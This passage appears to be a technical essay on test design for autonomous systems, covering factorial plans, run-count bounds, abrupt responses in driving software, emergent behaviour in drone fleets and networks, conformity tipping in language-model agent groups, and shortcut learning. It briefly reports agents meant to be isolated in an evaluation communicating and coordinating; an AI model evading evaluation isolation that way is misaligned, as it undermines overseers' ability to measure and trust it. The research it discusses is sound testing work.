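A tester who had run the full plan would not need the effects to find the failure, because it is visible in the raw results. Ten other runs in the plan, each differing from the failing combination in one condition, would confirm that all ten conditions are necessary. However, seven of the eight versions of the 128-run fraction omit the failing combination, so a tester who used one of them to save runs would miss the failure.

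Because of aliasing, each estimate from the fraction is the sum of eight effects. In the seven versions without the failure, four of these effects contribute +1/512 and four contribute −1/512, so every estimate is zero. In the remaining version, all eight contributions have the same sign and add up to 1/64 in magnitude. The tester then has one failure in 128 runs and 127 estimates of equal size, and cannot tell from them which conditions matter.

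Continuity plays no part in this second example, because its factors have no intermediate values.

### What a guarantee would cost

For factors that do vary continuously, the tester might hope that knowing how steep the response can be would replace the assumption about shape. Mathematicians call this limit the Lipschitz constant, *L*. To define it, scale every factor from 0 to 1 and let the distance between two settings *x* and *z* be the largest difference in any single factor. Then *L* is the smallest number for which

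|f(*x*) − f(*z*)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *z*)

holds for every pair of settings, where f is the response. If the response also runs from 0 to 1, then *L* = 1 means that it cannot go from worst to best unless at least one factor crosses its whole range. A response that uses its full scale cannot be gentler than that.

The tester predicts the response at an untested setting by taking the result of the nearest run. The prediction is wrong by at most *L* times the distance to that run. To guarantee an error of no more than *e*, every setting must therefore lie within *e*/*L* of some run. Each run covers a block that extends *e*/*L* in both directions along every factor, which makes the block 2*e*/*L* wide. Along one factor, *L*/2*e* such blocks fit side by side (rounded up to a whole number). With *d* factors, the tester needs one run in the middle of every block:

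N = (*L*/2*e*)^*d*

| Factors | Runs for *L* = 1, *e* = 0.1 | Runs for *L* = 5, *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 625 |
| 3 | 125 | 15,625 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 9,765,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 95 trillion |

At one simulated landing a minute, the ten-factor grid for the gentlest response would take almost nineteen years.

No arrangement of the runs can reduce this number. With fewer runs, the blocks do not fill the space, so some setting lies farther than *e*/*L* from every run. If every run returned the same value, the response at that setting could still be more than *e* above or below it without breaking the limit on steepness, and no analysis of the data could rule out either. A full two-level plan for ten factors has 1,024 runs, all at the corners. The centre is 0.5 away from each of them, so with *L* = 1 the plan guarantees the response there only to within 0.5, or half the scale.

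By comparison, a quadratic equation in ten factors has 66 coefficients, so 66 well-placed runs determine it if there is no scatter. The reduction from nearly ten million runs to 66 comes entirely from assuming that the response is quadratic.

The tester rarely knows *L* either. The steepest slope between any two runs gives only a lower limit on *L*. In the example of the failure band, all nine results are equal, so the estimated slope is zero. If the response has a jump, no finite *L* exists and the formula cannot be used. The tester could instead assume that every failure region is at least 0.2 wide in every factor. Five levels per factor, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, would then be certain to hit every such region. For ten factors, this again requires 9,765,625 runs.

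These worst-case figures apply when the tester knows only a limit on the system's steepness. A tester who also knows that seven of the ten factors have no influence needs only 125 runs. But continuity, even with a known limit on steepness, is not enough to justify a small test plan when there are many factors.

### Where abrupt changes come from

Programmers deliberately put some jumps into a system's responses. In two accidents, Tesla cars in the semi-autonomous Autopilot mode drove into stationary fire engines at high speed. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) offered a likely explanation in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* while the accidents were still under investigation. A moving car's radar produces many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers made the system ignore such objects and left the driver to respond to them. A tester who varied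 the speed of the vehicle ahead between 20 and 60 mph would have had no reason to expect a different response at zero.

Control engineers describe systems that change their behaviour in this way as hybrid systems. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) writes the motion of such a vehicle as

x_{k+1} = f_σ(x_k, u_k)

where x_k is the vehicle's state at time step k (its position and speed, for instance), u_k is the control command, and σ is a mode that takes one of a limited number of values. Each function f may be perfectly smooth, but σ switches from one value to another with nothing in between. A neighbouring car that was going to yield may suddenly cut in. Sometimes the vehicle's own motion follows the same equation before and after the switch, and only the requirements change. When a parked van blocks the view, a speed that was safe a moment ago may no longer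 be safe. If the tester's response is the margin between the actual speed and the safe speed, it jumps even though the car does nothing different.

Most neural networks are continuous functions, but they can be very steep. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds them up and passes the result through a continuous curve, and a chain of continuous functions is itself continuous. If each of twenty layers can magnify a difference by a factor of up to two, the whole network can magnify it by up to 2²⁰, or about a million. The actual figure may be far lower, but continuity does not guarantee this.

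The system must also turn the network's output into a decision, usually by choosing the option with the highest score. Suppose the drone's network scores the pad at 0.52 and the roof at 0.48, and each lux of lost light lowers the pad's score by 0.01 and raises the roof's by the same amount. After a loss of 2 lux the scores are equal, and after a loss of 3 lux the roof leads by 0.51 to 0.49. Each score has changed gradually, by only 0.03, but the landing point has moved twenty metres.

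Route planners make the same kind of choice. If one route round a building takes 60 seconds and the other 61, a slightly stronger headwind on the faster route can make the drone take the other one. The flight time does not jump, because the two routes take equally long at the point where the planner switches, but the noise over a school on one of the routes does. A response close to what the planner minimises can therefore look smooth even when the drone's behaviour changes abruptly.

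A pass/fail response has only two values, so it must jump somewhere unless the system always passes or always fails. Random variation can smooth the jump if the tester measures how often the system passes. Suppose the drone switches from camera to satellite navigation below a certain light level, and its light readings scatter with a standard deviation of 1% of the tested range. Near that level, the drone will switch during some flights and not others, and the probability of switching follows a smooth curve. If the scatter is normally distributed, the curve's steepest slope is about 0.4/0.01 = 40. This makes the response continuous again, but with *L* = 40 and *e* = 0.1 the formula gives 200 levels per factor, or eight million runs for three factors.

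Feedback can either smooth a response or make it steeper. A good flight controller measures a deviation and pushes the aircraft back, so small disturbances die out. This is one reason factorial plans suit flight performance. If the correction makes the next deviation larger, small differences grow. A deviation of 1 cm that doubles every second exceeds 10 m after ten seconds. The response after any fixed time may still be continuous, but its steepness doubles every second.

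Designers sometimes give a system memory to stop it from switching rapidly between two modes. For example, a drone might switch to satellite navigation when the light falls below 40 lux and return to the camera only when the light rises above 60. At 50 lux it may then be in either mode, depending on whether the light was last below 40 or above 60. The tester therefore can't treat landing error as a function of light level without including earlier light levels as a further factor. Several machines that react to one another can also produce abrupt changes that none of them would produce alone.

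### What measurements on driving systems have found

The direct way to check for abrupt changes is to alter the input slightly and see whether the output changes in proportion. In early 2018, software testers did this with the obstacle detector in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The detector processes frames from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and each frame normally contained more than 100,000 measured points. The testers took 1,000 recorded frames at a time and added a few points at random outside the area where the car could drive, where the software was supposed to filter out everything.

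| Extra points per frame | Frames in which the detector found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one frame, ten extra points made a pedestrian disappear from the results. Baidu's engineers confirmed the fault. The true rates may be higher, because the testers compared only the number of obstacles, and a false obstacle could have offset a missing one. However, they tested single frames without the software that tracks obstacles between frames, so a lost pedestrian might have reappeared a moment later.

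The averages in the table rise steadily with the number of points, and a simple curve would fit them well. In each frame, however, the detector either finds the pedestrian or does not. A tester who analysed only the averages could predict how often the detector misses obstacles but could not tell which frames were dangerous.

Newer driving systems show both gradual and abrupt responses. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined vision-language-action models, which are networks that take in camera images, put their reasoning into words and output a path for the car. The experiment disturbed the models' input with increasing strength and recorded when the average path error first exceeded a 15% limit. It also recorded how severe the failures were once a disturbance had changed the stated reasoning, which happened 4,156 times across seven kinds of traffic situation.

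Lane-keeping tolerated less disturbance than stopping at signals or crossing intersections, with a limit of 50 on the experiment's scale compared with 70 for the other two. But when the reasoning changed, only 2.9% of lane-keeping failures fell into the two most severe categories, compared with 11.8% at stop signals and 8.8% at intersections. Lane-keeping mostly produced small, continuous deviations from the path. A tester who looked only at the disturbance limits would have judged lane-keeping the most fragile task and might have missed that failures in the other two were more often severe. The percentages cover only cases in which the reasoning had already changed, so they do not show how often a slight disturbance causes a serious error.

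Testers can also draw conclusions about untested conditions, even when the response jumps, if a system that passes a difficult test always passes the easier ones. A single pass at the most difficult combination then covers all the easier ones, and the tester needs to know only which direction is harder for each factor. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call an autopilot with this property rational. They also define determinacy, which means that if an autopilot completes a manoeuvre from one state, it must also complete it from every state along the way. Most test methods assume both properties, but most of the eight open autopilots in their study did not satisfy them.

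The first property can fail when a car chooses between waiting and going. Suppose the car has to turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle. If the vehicle is three seconds away, the car waits, and if it is ten seconds away, the car turns safely. At five seconds, the car decides to go but does not clear the road in time. It fails this test even though the three-second test looks harder. In a two-level plan with gaps of three and ten seconds, the car passes both tests, as in the constructed example with the failure band.

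A lack of determinacy causes a different problem. An autopilot may complete a full lane change but behave differently if the tester starts it halfway through, in what looks like the same situation. What happened earlier may affect the result, as with Sage's directory server. The tester therefore can't treat the successful lane change as evidence about all the positions and speeds the car passed through.

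Li and colleagues also warn against tests that are too hard. If another car cuts in so closely that no braking could prevent a collision, the tester learns nothing about the autopilot from the failure. This problem affects factorial plans in particular, because they place most of their runs at extreme levels. Setting the levels too far apart produces corner runs that no autopilot could pass, while setting them too close together leaves out difficult conditions that the car can handle and will encounter.

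All these measurements come from driving systems, and a delivery drone may be more or less sensitive. The measurements are still enough to reject the general assumption that an autonomous system responds in proportion to small changes.

### The case against designed experiments

Sparrow and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses write that the state space of advanced autonomous systems is too large to test exhaustively, and too complex and nonlinear for design of experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) argue more specifically that traditional designed experiments cannot provide the statistical assurance needed when a weapon must have a very low probability of causing a catastrophe.

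Both papers attribute the difficulty to nonlinearity. Porter and colleagues later described it as a concern about "discontinuities", although they suspect that some apparent jumps are gradual responses to a factor nobody varied. A response can be nonlinear without being discontinuous. A quadratic surface is one example, and a central composite plan handles it without difficulty. Tate (2019) comes closer to the real problem in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, writing that testers cannot assume smooth behaviour between design points and that responses may be "non-smooth or fractal". A fractal response has detail at every scale, so each finer grid of tests would reveal structure that the coarser one had missed.

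The 2018 claim is correct about guarantees, and the formula for the number of runs makes it precise, but the formula applies to every plan, not just to factorial ones. Sparrow and colleagues recommend searching for regions where small changes in the inputs change the outputs rapidly. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation on this kind of search, calls them performance boundaries. A search may find a failure sooner than a factorial plan would. If it finds none, the tester still has no guarantee about untested inputs, and Sparrow and colleagues concede that efficient search may not be sufficient. They also know of no general theory that predicts how extensive the regions of unanticipated behaviour are. Without such a theory, a tester needs knowledge of the particular system to justify a minimum width for failure regions.

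Sparrow and colleagues argue mainly from the software's use of recursion, feedback loops, parallel processing and large amounts of training data. These features make abrupt changes possible, but they do not establish that any given system has a rough response. Feedback also keeps aircraft stable, and training can make a network less sensitive as well as more. Only measurements on the system itself can show how steep its response is in the conditions that matter.

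The objection rests on the number of factors as well as on jumps. Sparrow and colleagues exempt systems that decide by simple thresholds, such as anti-lock brakes, because the state spaces of these systems have few dimensions and traditional testing works well on them. A single threshold on a single factor is easy to find. The tester starts with one test on each side of it and then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, which shrinks to 1/1,024 of the original range after ten midpoint tests. If the threshold depends on nine other factors, the tester has to repeat the search for each combination of them. Even with only two levels per factor, that takes 512 searches and more than 5,000 tests, and the threshold could still be different at the levels in between.

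The researchers do not propose abandoning designed experiments. Tate objects to relying on them alone, but says the older tools "aren't useless". He lists ten recurring challenges in testing autonomous systems and matches design of experiments to six of them, including emergent behaviour. The Department of Defense took a similar position in its 2025 guidebook, which includes scientific test design alongside adversarial testing, which looks for conditions that make the system fail, and runtime assurance, which monitors the system in operation and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe.

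## What does emergent behaviour add to the problem?

Suppose four delivery drones reach the crossing of two flight corridors at the same moment, one from each direction. Each follows the rule of giving way to any drone on its right. Every drone has another on its right, so all four hover until their batteries run low. With three drones or fewer, at least one has no drone on its right, so it crosses and the others follow. A tester who flew each drone alone, then every pair, then every group of three would record fourteen successes (4 + 6 + 4) and see a failure only when all four flew together.

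The deadlock is emergent because no drone can produce it alone, but anyone who knows the rule and the four positions can work it out. Philosophers call such an effect weakly emergent, meaning that someone who knew everything about the parts and their arrangement could derive it, if only by simulating them step by step. Nobody could derive a strongly emergent effect even with that knowledge. Whether strong emergence exists is disputed, but testers don't need to settle it. If an effect were strongly emergent, no simulation built from the parts would show it, and a result from one group of machines would give no grounds for predicting another. If an effect is weakly emergent, a tester can model the parts, run the models together and compare the outcome with reality. The derivation may still be far too long to carry out, or start from a wrong model of a part.

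Testers also call behaviour emergent when it is merely surprising. Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a short cut through a cornfield because it does not distinguish roads from other surfaces. The car would do this with nobody else around, so the behaviour isn't emergent. The tester left surface type out of the factors and can fix that by varying it. For the deadlock, the tester has to vary which machines are present.

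The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists emergent behaviour among the areas where testing will be critical to avoid costly rework.

### Inside a system, between systems, and with people

The interacting parts can be modules of a single machine. A new obstacle detector may connect only to the route planner but still change everything that depends on the planner. Porter and colleagues recommend removing whole modules or feeding them corrupted inputs to see how far performance falls. They also recommend swapping a sensor and measuring how much time, data and computing power the system needs to regain its old performance. Old test results may no longer hold after each software change, and they see "no clear path forward" to repeating the old tests robustly, cheaply and quickly.

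Separate machines can affect one another without communicating or even detecting each other. One system's actions may create a situation that the other never met in training. People usually handle such encounters well. When four drivers meet at a road junction, for example, one waves another through. The drones in the example have no rule for settling such an encounter. Porter and colleagues therefore expect the problem to grow as autonomous systems meet each other more often and people less often.

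Most systems still include people as operators or supervisors, and their performance does not change linearly with workload. It is low when they have very little or far too much to do, with a plateau in between and a steep drop on either side. A tester who sets workload only at those two extremes will miss the range in which supervision works. Boredom and complacency also take time to develop, so a short test with new operators is unlikely to reveal them.

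Operators' trust in the system is also difficult to test. If the test plan requires operators to use the system, the tester cannot learn whether they would rely on it in the field. If use is optional, the operators decide which runs take place, and the tester loses control of a factor. Porter and colleagues suggest combining planned runs with free use.

### A kink and a jump

Interaction can produce a threshold even when every part follows the same simple rule. Consider a large number *N* of nodes, such as drones that relay each other's messages. Each pair is linked at random with the small probability *c*/*N*, so each node has about *c* links on average. Let *S* be the share of nodes in the largest connected group, within which a message can reach every node.

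A node is outside this group if it has no link to any of the *SN* nodes inside. The probability of that is (1 − *c*/*N*)^(*SN*), which approaches exp(−*cS*) as *N* grows. It must equal the share of nodes outside the group, 1 − *S*, so

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

*S* = 0 always solves this equation. When *S* is small, the right-hand side is roughly *cS*, so a second solution can appear only if *c* is greater than 1. The largest group is a negligible share of the whole until the average exceeds one link per node. It contains 18% of the nodes at 1.1 links, 58% at 1.5 links, and 80% at 2 links. The response is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 2 at *c* = 1. A tester who measured only at 0.5 and 2 links would draw a straight line from 0% to 80% and predict 27% at one link, where the true value is zero.

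*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) analyses two networks of this kind that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network and its partner also works. Random damage leaves a fraction *p* of the nodes intact. Some of these are cut off from the largest group and stop working, so their partners stop too, which cuts off more nodes in the other network.

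Let *M* be the share of all the original nodes in each network that still work when the cascade ends. With *c* links per node in both networks, the published equations reduce to

M = p(1 − exp(−cM))²

The factor *p* is the chance of surviving the initial damage. One bracket is the chance that the station has a link to the working group, and the other is the same chance for its computer. For a single network, the bracket appears only once, which gives M = p(1 − exp(−cM)).

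The squared term turns the kink into a jump. When *M* is small, the right-hand side of the two-network equation is about *pc*²*M*², much smaller than *M*, so a small working group cannot sustain itself and the working share must be either substantial or zero. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate a threshold of *p* = 2.4554/*c*, where the working share is 1.2564/*c*. With four links per node, the threshold is reached when 61.4% of nodes survive, and just above it about 31% of all nodes still work.

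| Nodes intact after the initial damage | Still working, one network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

### What a two-level plan would find

Suppose a tester chooses 50% and 90% surviving nodes as the two levels. The working share is 0% at 50% and 84% at 90%, so the tester reports a main effect of 84 percentage points. That correctly describes the two settings, but a straight line between them gives the wrong working share in between. It predicts 42% at the midpoint of 70% surviving nodes, where the true share is 56%, and 21% at 60% surviving nodes, where the true share is 0%.

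Adding a centre point makes the dangerous prediction worse. The tester flies the midpoint, finds 56% instead of the expected 42%, and fits a quadratic through the three results, which predicts a working share of about 31% at 60% surviving nodes. The extra run shows that the response is curved, but the system looks better than expected, and the three results give no sign of a collapse.

Adding a second factor, the number of links per node, would show an interaction. With six links per node instead of four, 42% of the nodes still work at the low level and 89% at the high level. The extra links add 42 points at the low level and 5 at the high level, so the interaction is (5 − 42)/2 = −18.5 points. The tester would correctly conclude that links matter more when damage is heavy, but a response surface that changes gradually, with no threshold, could produce the same numbers.

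These calculations assume infinitely large networks. In a finite network, the jump is blurred because random damage does not remove exactly the intended share of nodes. If 61% of 100 nodes are meant to survive, the actual share has a standard deviation of √(0.61 × 0.39/100), or about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 nodes, it is about half a point. Buldyrev and colleagues show that the range over which some networks collapse and others survive also narrows in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of nodes.

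The average over many runs then follows a smooth curve, but near the threshold it matches almost no individual run, since some networks fail completely while others keep a third of their nodes or more. The scatter between repeated runs at one setting is more informative than their mean. If the results fall into two clusters, the tester has probably found a threshold, and a plan with one run per setting would not show the clusters.

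Tests also need to run longer near the threshold. The average number of stages in a collapse grows in proportion to 1/√(distance from the threshold), so at a quarter of the distance the collapse takes about twice as many stages. A tester who ends the test too early could record a network as working while it is still collapsing.

The model assumes random links and a strict one-to-one dependence between two networks, and no real fleet has either. Drones link mainly to their neighbours, and many have some backup if a partner fails, so the model can't predict the threshold of a real system. It does show that dependence between parts is enough to cause an abrupt change, without an abrupt rule, a neural network or an unusual condition.

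### Tipping points in groups of language-model agents

Recent experiments have measured thresholds in groups of agents, programs that use a large language model to choose what to do. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents, usually 50 per group, a choice between two opinions, A and B. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, told it which opinion each of the others currently supported, and asked for its own choice. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

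Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described almost all the individual choices. If *m* is the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, the probability that an agent chooses A is

P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is their own bias towards A. The group settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)].

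This equation can have several solutions. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, for example, an agent facing an evenly divided group chooses A about 60% of the time. A large group that starts evenly divided ends with 99% support for A. But if more than about 60% of a large group supports B at the start, the group ends with 97% support for B, even though every member is biased towards A. The group's final position therefore jumps when its starting position crosses this threshold, although each agent's response changes smoothly.

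In the experiments, groups using the model Gemma 3 27B always settled on the same side of one pair of opposed views on gender classification when they started evenly divided. When 70% of a group started on the other side, some runs ended on each side, and when 90% did, almost all runs stayed there. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, groups using the same model always came back to renewable energy. Both outcomes can persist for more than 60% of the opinion pairs tested with Gemma, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. A tester who always started with an even split would get consistent results and never learn of the other outcome.

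Emergent behaviour can also depend on the size of the group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) used a naming game, in which two agents at a time choose a word and score points if they match. For one pair of words, a single agent using Meta's Llama model preferred the first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. Tests with one or two agents would have suggested the wrong word for these groups. The size at which a group's choice became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For the larger groups, the researchers sampled choices from the models' measured word probabilities because running the models would have taken too much computing.

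Even within one model, a threshold can depend on the direction of change. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), some agents always chose the same word. For large groups based on a DeepSeek model, the calculated share of such agents needed to move the rest from "sadness" to "joy" was 3%, while the reverse change needed more than 63%. The thresholds between "joy" and "anger" were closer, at 21% and 29%. In small groups, the threshold could vary substantially between runs.

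Thresholds measured on one task do not transfer easily to another. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) reports a failed attempt to predict the final state of networks of agents assessing factual claims. The thresholds measured on one set of claims did not hold for a second, because they depended on what each claim asserted. The model reproduced the results once the experimenters used each claim's own threshold. A tester of a similar system would have to measure the threshold again for every new task, which removes much of the benefit of having a model.

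*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models an emerging but still unreliable methodology, because the agents behave inconsistently and with biases. That caution is warranted when the results are used to predict how human societies behave, but it matters less to someone testing language-model agents, because the agents are the systems under test. The experiments are still artificial, with identical agents that exchange single words or opinions. They give testers reason to expect thresholds in larger deployments, but little indication of where those thresholds lie.

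### Which systems to test together

The problem with four drones at the crossing did not appear in any test of one, two or three. Pairwise tests also miss problems in other groups, for less obvious reasons. In a single network, a wide spread in the number of links per node protects against random failures, because a few well-connected hubs hold the rest together. Buldyrev and colleagues found that when two networks depend on each other, a wider spread with the same average number of links makes them more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. A tester who compared two designs by testing each network separately would therefore recommend the worse one.

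A third element can change how two others interact just by being present. In the naming game of *Indirect tipping*, making a third word available raised or lowered the share of fixed agents needed to replace one word with another, although none of those agents promoted the third word. A tester could not work out the three-word result from the thresholds for each pair, even though those thresholds were correct for the pairs.

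Porter and colleagues likewise predict that testing military systems in pairs will not be enough, because the effect of one pair's interaction can spread to other systems and some effects need more than two systems at once. They want testers to examine together all the systems that would take part in a mission. The number of possible groups makes this difficult. Ten kinds of system can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty kinds can form more than a million. Each group needs its own test plan covering wind, light and all the other conditions.

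Their proposal narrows the choice in stages. Testers first draw a network in which every node is a system and every link is an interaction. They label each link with its probability, its importance to the mission, and its brittleness, which is lower if a person between the two systems can adapt. Testers then use network analysis to rank the groups. A short chain of interactions may need little attention if it is unlikely and involves a person, while a chain of five links may matter a great deal if the mission depends on it and no part of it can adapt. Experts supply the first labels, and testers correct them as data come in.

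In the second stage, testers run the selected groups through many simplified simulations to look for unusual behaviour. They can simplify the systems, the surroundings or both. Porter and colleagues think it may be easiest to keep the real decision software and simplify the surroundings, but they say nobody yet knows which choice works better or how much detail is enough. Testers then repeat the interesting cases in detailed simulations and use the results to choose a small number of live tests.

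The last part is a regular joint exercise for autonomous systems from all the armed services. It would include systems already in use, because a new system can change how older ones behave. Testers would let encounters happen instead of planning each run. They would record the encounters with instruments built into every system and check afterwards whether the simulations reproduce them.

The order of these stages is sensible because it saves the expensive tests for the cases most likely to need them. Each stage can fail, in ways that Porter and colleagues largely acknowledge. The network analysis depends on an accurate description of the links, and the statistical methods are new. A deeper difficulty is that experts can label only the interactions they have thought of, while the proposal is also meant to find unexpected ones. Ranking links by importance could also miss a threshold like the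 one in the random network, which depends on the average number of links rather than on any single link.

Simple simulations are least reliable near a threshold. In the two-network model with 62% of the nodes intact, a simulation with an average of 4.0 links per node predicts that 37% of the nodes will still work. If the real average is 3.9, only 2.5% lower, the threshold rises to 63% and everything fails. Detailed simulation can correct this error only if testers choose to run that case, and one military programme reported in 2020 that its detailed simulations ran slower than real time.

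The live exercise provides real data but little control. Porter and colleagues concede that it would be nearly impossible to diagnose the exact cause of an unexpected behaviour during the exercise, because too many things vary at once. Unplanned encounters leave many effects aliased, so more controlled tests would have to follow. The exercise can show that a simulation is wrong, but agreement on the encounters that occurred is weak evidence that the simulation is right about others.

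They also note that there is little theory about what makes emergent behaviour more or less likely. In 2020 they thought the problems of testing for it were probably more than five years away, but that solutions would take a long time to develop. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described real interactions between AI agents as about to increase, and the agents' behaviour at scale as still very uncertain. These agents are software working in shared codebases and markets, so they are only loosely comparable to military machines.

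*Emergence World* (2026) presents a platform for observing groups of agents over several days. It argues that short tests of single agents remain necessary but cannot settle whether a deployment is acceptable if long interactions decide the outcome. It also warns that groups that collapsed and groups that governed themselves stably could score similarly on a single response variable, such as voter turnout. A tester who recorded only turnout would then see no effect to investigate.

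### When runs influence one another

Interaction also changes what counts as a run. If fifty drones land together on one evening, the tester obtains fifty landing errors but has tested the group only once. Suppose the errors of any two drones have the correlation ρ, because the drones disturb each other's air or queue for the same pad. The average of *n* errors is then only as precise as the average of

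n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For fifty drones and ρ = 0.1, that is 8.5. Adding more drones helps very little, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

Runs designed to be separate may still not be independent. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another in an evaluation had communicated, and many went on to act together. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.01 would make 1,200 results equivalent to about 92 independent ones.

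A run can also depend on the one before it through the state of the group. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that always supported one opinion, gradually changed how many there were and which opinion they supported, and then reversed the sequence. At the same setting, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had influenced it before. In one case, 35 such agents moved a group of 50 to the opposite opinion, and the group kept that opinion after they were gone. The group's agents remembered nothing, but their current opinions preserved the effect.

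Randomising the order of the runs, the usual protection against drift, would spread the effects of earlier runs over all the settings, where they would look like scatter, but would not remove them. The tester can restart the group before each run and treat the whole group as the unit of analysis, but this gives far fewer data points. Every restart also needs a starting state, which becomes another factor, like the warm-up of Sage's directory server.

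## What changes when the tester cannot see inside the system?

Test pilots fly an aircraft near the edges of its envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely, and infer that it is safe in between, rather than testing every speed and weight it will meet in service. Aerodynamics justifies this inference because it predicts where the edges are and how the aircraft's response changes as it approaches them. For example, lift increases with the square of airspeed, so a given wing's stall speed increases with the square root of the aircraft's weight. An aircraft that stalls at 50 m/s will stall at 55 m/s when it weighs 21% more. A tester can check this calculation in a single flight and apply the same theory to the next aircraft.

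There is no theory of learned decisions, and the "physics of decision making", as Porter and colleagues call it, can differ completely from one system to another. A driving examiner has no theory of decisions either, but knows a great deal about people. Eyes and reflexes work in much the same way from person to person, and a sixteen-year-old has used them since birth, so a brief eye test is enough. The examiner can't assume any of this about a self-driving car.

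The less testers know about how a system works, the less they can generalise from the conditions they tested, so they need more runs. A landmine and a sentry robot that shoots approaching enemies perform much the same task, but testers already know that a pressure-triggered mine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. If they don't know how the robot chooses targets, they have to test how it responds to each new uniform, posture or kind of light.

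### Uncertainty that more runs cannot reduce

Testers using a standard test plan treat imprecise measurement and scatter as the main sources of error, and more runs reduce both. They also assume that the factors they varied are the ones that cause the behaviour. Porter and colleagues consider this assumption unsafe for decisions, because the information a decision should be based on often comes mixed with irrelevant information. A black box may respond to the irrelevant part.

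One example is a car that has to detect the edge of the road. The ground often rises at the edge because of a kerb, pavement or bank. A car trained and tested in such places may learn to look for the rise, and will appear to detect the edge well. Such a car would drive off a cliff, because the ground does not rise there.

According to *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), neural networks tend to learn simple cues that happen to predict the right answer in the training data, rather than the intended rule. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Training rewards correct predictions on that data. The cue may predict the answer better there than the feature that matters, but it stops working when conditions change.

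The edge of the road is aliased with the rise in the ground, much as payload was with the interaction of wind and light in the drone's half fraction, but here the tester's records do not include the rise. A hundred successful drives along kerbed streets show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such streets is below about 3%, and a thousand lower the limit to 0.3%. Neither limit applies to the cliff. Testing more cars does not help either, because machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, as Sparrow and colleagues warn.

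If the tester suspects a particular cue, a factorial plan can expose it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this with robots that take instructions in words. It writes the intended behaviour as π(A | U, T), meaning that the action A depends on the task T and the relevant visual information U. A robot that has learned a shortcut follows π(A | U, Z) instead, where Z is an irrelevant visual cue that accompanied the task in training. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot always saw a blue tablecloth when it had to pick up a cup and a green one when it had to wipe the table:

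| Instruction | Blue cloth | Green cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | as in training | crossed |
| Wipe the table | crossed | as in training |

An ordinary test uses only the combinations of instruction and cue seen in training, so a robot that ignores its instructions can pass by following the cue. Crossed trials, which pair an instruction with the cue for a different task, show which one the robot follows. The paper counts a crossed trial as a shortcut if the robot attempts the cue's task, and reports shortcuts as a share of all crossed trials. No trial can be both a success and a shortcut, so if 30% of crossed trials succeed and 50% are shortcuts, the remaining 20% failed for some other reason.

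The table crosses two factors, the tablecloth and the instruction, in a full factorial plan, so the method is still useful when the tester cannot see inside the system. The list of factors becomes unreliable, however, because the tester can include the tablecloth only after thinking of it as a possible factor.

### Two explanations for a jump

Suppose the car in the cliff example keeps 5 cm of clearance from the edge for every centimetre that the ground rises there. It then stays 60 cm from a 12 cm kerb and 50 cm from a 10 cm bank, but keeps no clearance from a flat verge or a cliff, where the ground does not rise. A tester who uses the type of road as a factor sees two safe results and then a car going over a cliff, even though the clearance changes gradually with the rise.

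Porter and colleagues therefore deny that this is a discontinuity in the car's behaviour. The car processed the cliff in the same way as the kerb, and the tester was wrong about how it worked. The car's response is y = f(z), where z is the rise and f is continuous. The tester varies x, the type of road, and z = g(x) drops abruptly at the cliff. The jump is in g, which describes the world.

The 2018 claim that the state space is too nonlinear for designed experiments rests on the opposing view that f itself is irregular. Porter and colleagues think this is less likely for neural networks than for systems built from explicit rules. They argue that a network, which can approximate almost any function, has probably processed all situations in the same way. But a single process can produce an abrupt change, as when the drone mistook a roof for its landing pad.

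Observations can distinguish the two explanations:

| What the tester does | If the car uses a hidden cue | If the response is irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only the listed factor and holds everything else fixed, including the suspected cue | The behaviour stays the same | The jump remains, however small the step |
| Plots the results against the suspected cue | They follow a gradual curve | They still jump or look erratic |
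| Tests new places where the cue is absent | The car fails there too | The cue does not predict the failures |

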